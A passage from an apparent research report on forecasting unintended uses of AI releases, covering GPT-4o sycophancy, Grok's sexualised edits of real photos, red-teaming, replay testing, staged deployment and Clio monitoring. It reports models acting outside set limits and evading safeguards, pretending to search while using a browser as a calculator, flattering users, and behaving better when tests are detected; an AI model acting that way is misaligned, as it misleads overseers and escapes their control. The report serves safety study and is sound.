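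Users' attachment to GPT-4o also made it harder for OpenAI to correct the problem, because withdrawing the model could hurt the people who had come to rely on it most. When OpenAI replaced it with a newer model, some users reacted as if they had lost a friend. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests, quotes a user who compared the change to "meeting a new person". Others described GPT-4o as a source of healing.

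### How Grok users sexualised photographs of real people

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI was offering Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" mode for sexual content. Within weeks, a coalition of consumer and privacy groups asked American authorities to investigate. Their letter, Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), warned that the tool would help people make intimate images of others without their consent.

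EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation that signed the letter, explained that the Spicy mode was not available for uploaded photographs. But the tool could still create nude images resembling particular people, which the groups considered especially harmful for celebrities and children.

On 29 December, xAI gave users of the social network X a feature for altering real photographs. According to The Independent, people could use it to remove someone's clothes or put them in a sexual pose. When the coalition wrote again on 5 January, in Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026), it recalled that in August the generator had been a separate app that made it harder to use real photographs. The separate app, like Bitcoin's old limit on script size, had prevented a use that became easy once the obstacle was gone.

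The abuse began almost immediately. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok generated about 3 million such images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that showed children.

The estimate depends on the accuracy of an AI tool, which the group used to decide which images in a sample were sexualised. The group also did not look at the requests behind the images, so some of the three million may show invented people, and the number of altered photographs is unknown. Even if only one in a hundred was an altered photograph of a real person, that would be 30,000 images.

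xAI limited photo editing to paying users on 9 January, eleven days after launch. As Engadget observed, this made the abuse a premium feature without stopping it. On 14 January, X restricted the undressing of real people. OpenAI had begun to restore the earlier GPT-4o within four days of its release, by comparison, although its problem was harder to see.

Canada's privacy commissioner later concluded that xAI had broken the country's privacy law by launching the tool without appropriate safeguards "from the outset". IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* also quotes a company filing that lists nonconsensual imagery among the risks of Grok's more permissive modes, though this had already happened by the time of the filing.

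xAI offered sexual content as a feature, so only the use of real people's images without their consent can count as unintended. That use is labelled "accepted" because the coalition's letter had described it four and a half months before the editing feature appeared, and xAI released the feature without an adequate safeguard. The letter was addressed to the authorities, so xAI's staff may have paid it little attention. But they would hardly have needed it, because the danger of a tool that could both edit photographs and produce nudity was obvious.

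### The forecasts side by side

| Release | What people forecast | What happened | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fake news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam | No strong evidence of misuse in nine months | False alarm |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Writing assistants, dialogue, translation and speech recognition | People also used language models for programming | Missed, but welcome |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Mainly political disinformation, with spam on an earlier list | Spam for dubious medical products | Underrated |
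| GPT-3, 2020 | As above | Role-play of racist fantasies | Missed, on the public record |
| GPT-4o, 2024, and its April 2025 update | Emotional reliance, with early signs that seemed benign | Personal advice and companionship became common | Underrated |
| Grok's photo editing, December 2025 | Intimate images of real people without consent | An estimated 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, some of them altered photographs | Accepted |

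Someone had named four of these six uses before release, the same proportion as in the blockchain cases. This match means little because neither set is a random sample.

In both "underrated" cases, OpenAI had pictured a dangerous user as someone with a plan, such as a propagandist or a hacker, and built its limits and tests around that person. It gave less thought to petty spammers and to ordinary people with personal problems, who are far more numerous. The company noticed this itself in 2025, when it wrote that the safety tests that could stop a release mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user.

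In Grok's case, by contrast, better forecasting would not have helped much. Outsiders had already supplied a good forecast, but the developer did not act on it before launch.

### What the public record leaves out

Developers rarely publish their internal forecasts. Outsiders know OpenAI's early risk assessments for GPT-3 mainly through a summary the company wrote almost two years after the release. A system card is more reliable evidence because it has a fixed date, but a company may leave out fears that would embarrass it or give criminals ideas.

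Companies also choose which misuse to report. They have good reason to publicise attackers they have stopped, because it makes them look vigilant, and less reason to mention abuse they missed. OpenAI's frank account of sycophancy followed a failure that its users could see. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that reporting incidents is largely voluntary outside the European Union, so incident databases underrepresent developers' failures and are skewed towards high-profile misuse. Grok was unusual because people posted the images on a public network, where a campaign group could count them without xAI's help.

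Even when companies publish figures, outsiders can rarely check them. Anthropic used one of its own models to judge whether Claude was sycophantic, although its staff also checked a small number of conversations by hand. OpenAI warned that its estimates of attachment to ChatGPT might change substantially as its methods improve, so a rise from 0.15% to 0.2% next year could mean that more people had become attached, or just that OpenAI had become better at detecting attachment. Clinicians who rated the model's answers on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

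In 2022, OpenAI wrote that it was looking for ways to share statistics on safety incidents. If the company regularly published counts of each type of misuse, along with its number of users, outsiders could check whether it was preparing for the right types.

Prevented uses would be hard to count even with full access to a company's records. A propagandist whom OpenAI turned away in 2020 may have given up, written the articles by hand or gone to another developer. OpenAI would have had the same record in each case, a rejected application, so it could not have known whether its forecast had prevented any harm.

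## What can red-teaming before release find, and what does it miss?

Red-teaming can show that a model will help with a misuse someone has already described. It is much worse at showing how often people will want that help, and it rarely finds a use that no tester has thought of.

### How laboratories test a model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes tests in which specialists in chemical and biological defence tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help. They then scored its contribution, or "uplift", from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might have). The biology experts gave it a median score of 2. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0, so the result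 depends a good deal on which experts the company asks.

Models often refuse dangerous requests, which can make them look less capable than they are. Anthropic therefore ran these tests mostly on an earlier version without the usual safeguards. The scores estimate what an attacker could get from the model if the safeguards failed.

Anthropic also uses automated tests with thresholds it sets in advance. On two long planning tasks in virology, it treats any score above 0.80 as notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic plans to drop another of its biology tests, partly because the automated grader may reject approaches that would work and accept some that wouldn't.

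OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers requests that have caused problems before, attempts to get around the model's safeguards over several turns of conversation, and outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI also repeated attacks that had worked in earlier rounds of testing, ran programs that search for new ones, and simulated the model's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

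Outside testers can find gaps even when they have little time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment that took 18 days from first access to final report. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The case is labelled "caught", although versions with all their safeguards had always refused these requests, so the fault was in a second line of defence. SecureBio found it because somebody had already identified screening evasion as a danger and written a test for it.

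### Why a list of categories misses new uses

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) tracks three categories of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For ordinary misuse, companies use longer lists based on their usage rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model handled conversations about biological weapons better than its predecessor, but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. Fixed categories allow such comparisons because testers can put the same questions to each new model.

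This kind of test starts from a harm that somebody has named. Testers collect requests related to that harm, and a grader, often another model, judges whether the answers contain it. The grader passes answers that are harmful in some other way.

Suppose one person asks a model for 500 polite, accurate and differently worded letters objecting to a new bus lane, and plans to submit them as the views of 500 residents. A grader looking for hatred, dangerous instructions or factual errors would pass every letter. The harm comes from the number of letters, which a grader reading them one at a time can't see.

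Experts who write their own prompts also tend to start from familiar harms. In *'The risk surface is massive'*, Smith (2023) interviewed Paul Röttger, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. His prompts included requests for an al-Qaeda recruitment message and for advice on self-harm. Röttger thought developers were getting better at handling known risks, but expected that "unknown risks will emerge" as more people adopted the models.

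Developers do add categories, but sometimes only after the use has become common, as OpenAI did with emotional reliance.

### How many tests it takes to see a rare behaviour

Even a known problem can escape testing if it is rare. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of uses, and testers try n independent and typical uses, the chance that they see it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behaviour occurs once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of finding it. If people then use the model 100 million times a day, the behaviour will occur about 100 times a day.

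Tests can also miss behaviour that is much more common than this. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of uses, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. So 10,000 tests without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 10,000. At 100 million uses a day, there could still be about 30,000 failures a day.

| Number of tests | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour | Daily cases that a clean result cannot rule out |
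|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 100 |

Red-teamers improve these odds by choosing requests that are likely to cause trouble. If the behaviour is a thousand times more common among their requests than in ordinary use, 10,000 tests will almost certainly reveal it. But the testers can't tell from those results how common it will be after release, and they have to know which kinds of requests to try.

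The calculation also overestimates what testing can find, because it assumes that the tests include every kind of use in proportion to how often it will occur. A use that nobody has invented yet has a share of zero in the tests, so the chance that it appears in n tests is 1 − (1 − 0)^n, which is zero however large n is.

Testers may also see a problem without recognising it, as some of OpenAI's did with GPT-4o's sycophancy.

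### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A model's answers vary, so a request it refuses nearly every time may still succeed once in a thousand attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learned more from each test by measuring the probability that a request would produce the forbidden answer, even when that probability was tiny. They then looked at how the highest probabilities rise as the number of requests grows.

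Let Q(n) be the probability level that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that log(−log Q(n)) falls roughly linearly with log n. They fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities in a small sample and extended it to larger samples.

Suppose the most effective of 100 requests works once in a million attempts, and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 10,000. The probability has risen from 10^−6 to 10^−4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in requests, the most effective of 10,000 should work about once in 460 attempts, and the most effective of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer who had tried only 1,000 requests would know that the refusals were likely to fail at a larger scale.

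To test the method, Jones and colleagues used a model to write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific dangerous sentence, which takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any useful answer. When they used 900 requests to predict the most effective of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their sample sizes, 72% were that close.

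The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. This is useful because a forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. In a smaller experiment with full answers, the first method was right 75% of the time about whether at least one request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since a forecast of one in 60 could mean anything from one in six to one in 600. The method also assumes that requests after release will be of the same kind as those in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people will use models in new settings. Their 90,000th request is still for one of the same substances, so the method forecasts rare successes at a known kind of misuse.

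### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more typical by taking them from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. OpenAI samples recent conversations with an older model and removes identifying details.
2. It deletes the older model's last reply, and the new model writes another.
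3. An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and graders measure how often the known kinds occur.
4. After release, OpenAI repeats the measurements on real conversations and compares them with the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues applied replay to about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content and lying about tool use. They compared it with OpenAI's usual test, which reuses requests that have caused trouble before. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of the comparable cases, against 54% for the usual test.

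Replay did less well against the simple assumption that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate than this assumption overall, although it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame most of their largest errors on differences between the replay software and the live system, which engineers may be able to remove.

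Calculator hacking is also some evidence that replay can reveal a problem nobody has listed. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found it when they ran their audit on a simulated release of that model. But this is only one fairly common behaviour, and it is a malfunction rather than a new use.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) estimates that replay can't measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At 100 million uses a day, a behaviour too rare for replay to measure could still occur up to 500 times a day.

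Models also find replayed conversations harder to recognise as tests than invented ones, which matters because a model may behave better when it detects a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, the model classified nearly all the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Outsiders can use replay too, but less accurately. When Williams and colleagues repeated the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

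Replay tests a new model on old requests, so it can miss unintended uses that begin with new kinds of request. It might well have exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy, because people were already asking for personal advice and only the replies had changed. It would presumably have helped little with Grok's photo editing, because X users had little reason to ask for altered photographs before Grok could make them there. OpenAI acknowledges that past conversations may not match how people use a more capable model.

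The sample also left out business customers, other companies' software, temporary chats and users who don't share their data. Someone planning misuse has good reason to be in one of these categories.

### Can people or models imagine the missing uses?

A developer can test for a new use only after someone has thought of it. To come up with possible uses, the developer could hold a structured workshop, ask a language model for a list of possible harms, or consult a panel of forecasters.

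Blockchain upgrades provide a rough test of how well group review predicts unintended uses. No one is known to have raised file storage during Taproot's public review. Participants in the CREATE2 discussion foresaw one kind of fraud, but they overlooked another and predicted a disaster that has not happened. Both groups were mostly people who build such systems. Including fraud investigators or art dealers might have produced different ideas.

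An exercise by Anthropic suggests that the participants need not all be specialists. Five biologists with doctorates, working with experts on language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and a generalist team got the highest score for innovation. But the graders judged the plans on paper and had no later events to check them against. The teams also had to solve a stated problem, which is easier than noticing one that nobody has pointed out.

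Language models can produce long lists of possible misuses with little effort, but the lists may be repetitive. Anthropic's red-teamers found that Mythos 5.1 rarely generated novel ideas and kept returning to the same design, whatever they asked. Their work was on biological threats, so the model might be better at listing everyday abuses.

If a model's training data covers inscriptions, researchers can't use it to test whether it would have predicted them. A fair test would use an older model whose training data ended before a given release. Researchers could prompt it to list possible uses of the new capability, then compare the list with how people used it.

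Language models also have trouble forecasting how large a use will become. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models to predict a range of possible values for quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse. More capable models did worse on these forecasts. On 50 simulated epidemics, the rank correlation between a model's general ability and its accuracy was −0.62. More capable models did better when the growth was steady and followed by a similar fall, with a correlation of +0.61.

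In tests on American measles records from 1928 to 1962, more capable models were again better at forecasting two weeks ahead and worse at twenty. They detected the growth and raised the upper end of their range to follow it, so their forecasts were far too high when the growth stopped. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could end Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s, then gave middle estimates about seven million times too high. Telling the models what the numbers represented improved their forecasts for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation.

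New uses often grow this way. A developer who had asked a strong model to project the 2023 boom in Bitcoin inscriptions might have prepared for far more activity than occurred. Merrill and colleagues also found that this problem does not show up in yes-or-no questions about whether a value will pass some threshold, so such questions can make a model look like a better forecaster than it is. Their study gave models the early part of a trend, so it does not show whether models can predict a use before it begins.

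Panels of human forecasters can attach probabilities and dates to a use, but only after someone has asked about it. For example, a panel's organiser would have made Jimmy Song put a number on his forecast about large OP_RETURN outputs. It is unclear how well such panels would predict unintended uses of AI. The *Singapore Consensus* calls forecasting AI's effects on society one of the most central goals of risk assessment and "very challenging". It recommends revising forecasts as data on real use come in.

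### Test questions from the blockchain cases

The recurring causes of surprise on Bitcoin and Ethereum suggest five questions that reviewers can ask about any release. Unlike a list of harms, these questions direct attention to what has changed around a capability.

| Question | Blockchain example | Where to look in an AI release |
|---|---|---|
| Which limit has gone? | Bitcoin's limit on script size | Longer inputs, new file types, an end to waiting lists |
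| What has become cheap? | Transfers on Ethereum after Fusaka | The cost of a whole task, including failed attempts |
| Whose assumption breaks? | Owners of contracts that relied on the 2,300 gas limit | People who treat effort, fluency or a familiar voice as evidence |
| What can it be combined with? | Cheap witness data and large scripts | Other tools, leaked data, other companies' models |
| Who would profit? | Traders who could see other people's orders | Fraudsters, but also people who gain amusement, company or attention |

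These questions fit the blockchain cases because they came from those cases, so the AI releases from 2019 to 2025 are a slightly better test. Asking "Which limit has gone?" points directly to Grok's photo editing, which removed the need for a separate app. Asking "Who would profit?" might have drawn more attention to spammers when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers. It would also have led to a fairly low forecast for spam written with GPT-2.

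However, anyone who knows the outcomes can make the questions fit them. A proper test would have reviewers apply the questions to the next ten releases and record their answers before the outcomes are known.

### A worked example: refund claims by e-mail

The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At a steady pace, the cost would halve roughly every three months.

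Suppose a developer is about to release a small, cheap model that writes letters as well as the best model of a year ago. Its stated purpose is to help people with correspondence. Some people might put it to an unintended use, such as claiming refunds from online shops for goods that arrived in perfect condition.

The fraudster's patience is the first limit the new model removes. An earlier cheap model might have lost track of the thread after a few e-mails, so someone had to supervise each dispute. The new model can carry on the whole exchange.

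Suppose the computing for a dispute of twenty e-mails cost 65 cents a year ago and costs 5 cents now. If one false claim in a hundred succeeds and brings in $20, the average claim earns 20 cents. The scheme would have lost 45 cents per claim last year and would make 15 cents per claim today.

| When | Computing cost per claim | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 65 cents | 1 in 31 |
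| Now | 5 cents | 1 in 400 |
| In a year, at the same pace | 0.4 cents | about 1 in 5,200 |

Shop clerks may reasonably assume that nobody would write six times about $20 without a real complaint, and the model puts that assumption at risk. Someone could combine the model with leaked order records, which would make false claims convincing, or with a shop's own AI system if that system can grant refunds without human approval.

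Petty fraudsters would benefit, and so would honest customers who used to give up after the second e-mail. The same release could therefore lead to harmful and welcome uses that look almost identical from outside.

The calculation may also show that there is little to worry about. If each claim needs a new e-mail account that costs 30 cents, the total cost is now 35 cents. The fraudster still loses money, and would even if computing were free, because the account alone costs more than the average claim earns. The developer should then watch the price of accounts as well as the price of its own model.

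A useful forecast from this exercise would be: "There is a 20% chance that at least one large retailer will report, within a year of release, that disputed refunds under $50 have doubled." It specifies a use, a size and a date. The developer can also turn it into ordinary red-team tests, such as checking whether the model will invent damage to a parcel or write to 300 shops for one customer.

Falling costs are easy to overlook because companies test their most capable models most heavily, and those models' prices fall more slowly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $40 per million output tokens, which is lower than for the previous version but still substantial. A safety review limited to what the newest model can do for the first time would miss the refund scheme, which needs only the abilities models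 had last year, at this year's lower price.

### Would the questions produce too many false alarms?

Five questions about each of eight changes could easily produce forty predictions, of which perhaps two come true. A reviewer who spends half a day checking each one would need twenty working days. The check would rule out many predictions, as it does the refund scheme if accounts cost 30 cents.

For those that remain, a precaution is worth taking if

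chance of the use × harm the precaution would prevent > cost of the precaution

A 5% chance of $10 million in harm justifies spending up to $500,000 on a measure that would prevent all of it, even though the harm probably won't happen. Judging reviewers only by how often the harms they predict occur would discourage them from reporting such risks.

The objection is stronger when developers respond to a prediction by blocking something. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 says the model's filters will keep stopping some harmless requests because the company wanted a wider safety margin. OpenAI's length limit on GPT-3 also restricted harmless uses. Counting cases of a suspected use has much smaller drawbacks and doesn't restrict users, so it is the better response to most uncertain predictions. Blocking makes more sense when the harm would be severe or irreversible.

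The best predictions can also be hard to find in a long list. Reviewers can reduce this problem by giving each prediction a probability and recording which questions and which people have produced correct predictions before. When the probabilities are scored against what happened, anyone who assigns 50% to everything will soon have a poor score.

### Does publishing predicted misuse teach it?

Publishing a possible misuse may sometimes help attackers. Jason Carver described his variant of the CREATE2 fraud on a public forum in 2019, and an attacker used the same method against Tornado Cash four years later. The attacker could have learned it from Carver's post or worked it out independently. OpenAI's public list of ways to misuse GPT-2 had no visible ill effect in nine months, but the model was too unreliable for this to show whether publishing such lists is safe.

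Secrecy also has drawbacks, because a private warning may not reach everyone who needs it, as seems to have happened with address poisoning. A developer can tell a company about a fault in that company's software, but can't contact every shop that might receive false refund claims. The case for publishing a warning is therefore stronger when the potential victims are more widely scattered.

It also matters how much detail a warning contains, and whether defenders can act on it first. ChainSecurity published working code for the attack that EIP-1283 would have allowed. That was reasonable because the attack didn't work yet and the developers could still postpone the upgrade. If the fault had been in a live system, publishing the code would have helped thieves. SecureBio told OpenAI about the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra during testing, and described them publicly in December, after OpenAI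 had fixed them and released the model. For the most dangerous subjects, a company can publish an uplift score and keep the attack plan behind it secret.

If even naming a use seems risky, a developer can seal the forecast by publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint of the file that contains it, much as a Taproot output commits to a script without showing it. When the developer later reveals the file, anyone can check that it has not changed. The developer must also say at the start how many forecasts it has sealed, or it could seal many contradictory ones and reveal only those that came true. Sealing allows a forecast to be scored later, but it gives potential victims no warning in the meantime, so it suits dangers that they could do little about anyway.

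## When does staged deployment reveal an unintended use in time?

Staged deployment can reveal uses that no tester thought of, because real users have their own purposes. It helps most if such a use appears while the developer can still respond easily, before many people have been harmed by it or come to depend on it.

### From internal use to open weights

Developers tend to widen access in a similar order. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) described releasing research papers first, then hosted access, and finally the weights. Hosted access often has several stages.

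| Stage | Who takes part | What the developer can observe | What the developer can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees | Nearly every session, plus colleagues' complaints | Access, but not what the model has already done outside the company |
| Selected partners | Vetted organisations | Whatever records the contract allows, plus partners' reports | Access for any partner |
| Limited public access | People from a waiting list, or a small share of users | Records of use, and how these users differ from everyone else | The feature, before many people depend on it |
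| General access | Anyone who accepts the terms | Patterns across millions of conversations, complaints, news reports | The feature or model, at a cost to people who rely on it |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Download counts, and whatever people choose to publish | Almost nothing, since existing copies keep working |

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes two less visible ways to introduce a model. In shadow deployment, the new model answers live requests but nobody receives its answers. In a canary release, a small share of traffic goes to the new model. The paper cites an interview study whose title quotes an engineer: "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production". Shadow deployment is good for finding malfunctions, but it can't reveal a new use because people can't build on answers they never see. A canary release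 can reveal one, though it works better if users know they have something new to try.

### What a stage needs in order to reveal a use

To reveal an unintended use in time, a staged deployment must include people with a motive for that use, last long enough for them to work it out, and have someone watching for unexpected uses. OpenAI's early access for GPT-3 met these conditions well enough to reveal medical spam, although the company was mainly looking for propaganda. Its small trial of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o had suitable users, but nobody was measuring sycophancy.

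Coins on blockchain test networks are worthless, so nobody has a financial motive to exploit them. The Fusaka upgrade's dozen changes had three successful test runs, according to Consensys, but even two years of testing would not have attracted scammers.

One Fusaka proposal lets developers stage a change with real money at stake, by raising the number of blobs, the temporary storage for layer 2 networks, in small steps between upgrades. They could have raised the limit on computation per block in steps too. If they had raised it from 45 million to 50 million gas and held it there for a month, fees would have fallen less, but real scammers would have responded. Developers could then have counted dust transfers before going on to 60 million.

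### How long the uses took to appear

Anyone can use a blockchain upgrade from the first day, so the lags before unintended uses appeared indicate how long a stage would have needed to last even if it were open to everyone. The table adds Grok's photo editing for comparison. The last column gives the shortest of three stage lengths (30 days, 90 days or a year) that would have revealed the use with everyone taking part.

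| Release and use | Released | First clear record | Lag | Shortest sufficient stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's photo editing: sexualised images of real people | 29 December 2025 | A count covering eleven days | Days | 30 days |
| EIP-7702: sweepers | 7 May 2025 | Wintermute's warning, by 30 May 2025 | 23 days | 30 days |
| Fusaka: more address poisoning | 3 December 2025 | Counts up to mid-February 2026 | Weeks | Probably 30 days, otherwise 90 |
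| Taproot: inscriptions | 14 November 2021 | Dickinson's question to developers, 27 January 2023 | About 14 months | None of the three |
| Ethereum's launch: profiting from transaction order | 2015 | Reports of traders' tactics, 2017 | About 2 years | None of the three |
| CREATE2: replacing a trusted contract | Late February 2019 | The Tornado Cash attack, May 2023 | Over 4 years | None of the three |
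| CREATE2: theft through addresses with no history | Late February 2019 | The $3.5 million theft, January 2024 | Nearly 5 years | None of the three |

A 30-day stage would probably have revealed three of the seven uses, and a year would have revealed the same three. The first inscriptions appeared about thirteen months after Taproot, so a year-long trial would have ended a few weeks too early to reveal them.

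The fast uses met existing demand, whereas inscriptions first needed software and a market. Seven hand-picked cases can't show where the boundary between fast and slow uses lies, and a larger collection would surely include uses that took three to twelve months. The lags for CREATE2 are also upper limits, because earlier, smaller thefts may have gone unrecorded. Still, the pattern suggests that a month of staged access for the right people is worthwhile, and that after this month a developer usually gains more from continued monitoring than from delaying wider release.

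A 30-day stage would have left little time to respond even to the sweepers. According to Protos' *48% of Ethereum EIP-7702 uses linked to crime, says Wintermute*, Wintermute had issued its warning by 30 May, which would have left a week to check the finding and decide what to do. Transactions using EIP-7702 averaged 6,285 a day, or 0.37% of Ethereum's total, so anyone who watched only overall traffic would have missed the problem.

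### What a smaller group changes

Most stages admit only part of the public, which slows discovery. Suppose people come across a new use independently of each other, and that with everyone taking part the first discovery takes W days on average. If a share s of the public takes part for T days, then

chance of a discovery = 1 − e^(−s × T ÷ W)

If W is 3 days, a 30-day stage with 1% of the public has about a 10% chance of revealing the use. Admitting 10% of the public raises the chance to 63%. Because the formula multiplies s by T, admitting ten times as many people raises the chance as much as making the stage ten times as long.

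The formula assumes that participants are typical of the public. People with a motive for the use will find it sooner, and a stage that excludes them may never reveal it. The formula also overstates how well a stage reveals uses that need many people. For example, a few hundred people with access to a new kind of token may never create a market for it.

A small stage limits the harm people suffer while the developer responds. Suppose staff need to see 20 incidents before they recognise a pattern, and then need four days to stop the use. If general release causes 1,000 incidents a day, about 4,020 occur before staff stop it. Release to 1% of the public causes only 10 a day, so staff take two days to notice the pattern, but the total is about 60.

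The same reasoning applies to Grok, whose users made an estimated 3 million sexualised images in eleven days. At that rate, a trial with 1% of users would have produced about 30,000 in the same period. That is still a lot of harm, but xAI would have had ample evidence within hours if its staff had been checking for this use.

### How two companies staged releases in 2026

Anthropic staged its most capable models partly by giving different groups different abilities. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* reports that Claude Mythos went first to selected partners in April 2026, including Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. On 9 June it released a public version, Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier,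 the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

The 9 November versions follow the same plan. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and Fable 5.2 is open to all users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that its filters send many questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions in their fields.

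Security teams are well placed to discover what Mythos 5.2 can do to a computer network, but few are interested in fraud. Fable 5.2's users presumably include some fraudsters, but its filters block the abilities that worry Anthropic most. Blocked requests still show what people want. If requests for an unfamiliar kind of attack tripled in a month, Anthropic could learn of the demand without fulfilling them.

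Analysts would have to sort through many innocent requests first, because the filters are deliberately cautious. They triggered in less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the internal deployment of a model that can work on one task for very long periods. Monitored use by employees revealed that the model sometimes acted outside the limits they had set, in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it.

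OpenAI then repeated a few of the tasks that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old ones had, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and, after several weeks, had seen no further serious circumvention.

These were malfunctions rather than unintended uses, and internal stages are better at finding malfunctions. An employee doing an ordinary task can expose a model that oversteps its instructions, but has little reason to try spam or refund fraud. Pausing access also couldn't undo everything the model had done. In one incident it published a result outside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result, but other people had already built on it.

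### Watching for uses that nobody listed

Staff cannot read millions of conversations, and most users would not want them to. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to summarise conversations instead:

1. A language model notes the main features of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out identifying details.
2. The software groups conversations with similar descriptions.
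3. A language model gives each group a title and a short summary.
4. The software discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any summary that still contains private information.
5. Analysts explore the remaining groups, which may number in the thousands, and can look for those that are large or growing quickly.

Clio can group conversations about a use that nobody named in advance. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, it assigned 94% to the right category. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

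Clio can also detect harm that isn't visible in any single conversation. Anthropic used it to find many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same subject. None of the conversations broke the company's rules, but the accounts were coordinated, and Anthropic banned them. Clio might detect the 500 letters against a bus lane in the same way.

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. The company had tested this ability beforehand but did not believe it could anticipate every risk, so it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude was using a computer. Staff used the results to adjust safeguards and act against some accounts. For this kind of safety work, Anthropic keeps even small groups of conversations, and only a few authorised staff may trace them to individual accounts.

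The tool also helps correct existing filters. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how worrying each conversation was, then compared its ratings with what the filters had flagged. The filters had wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures as harmful. They had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group of role-plays on sensitive themes.

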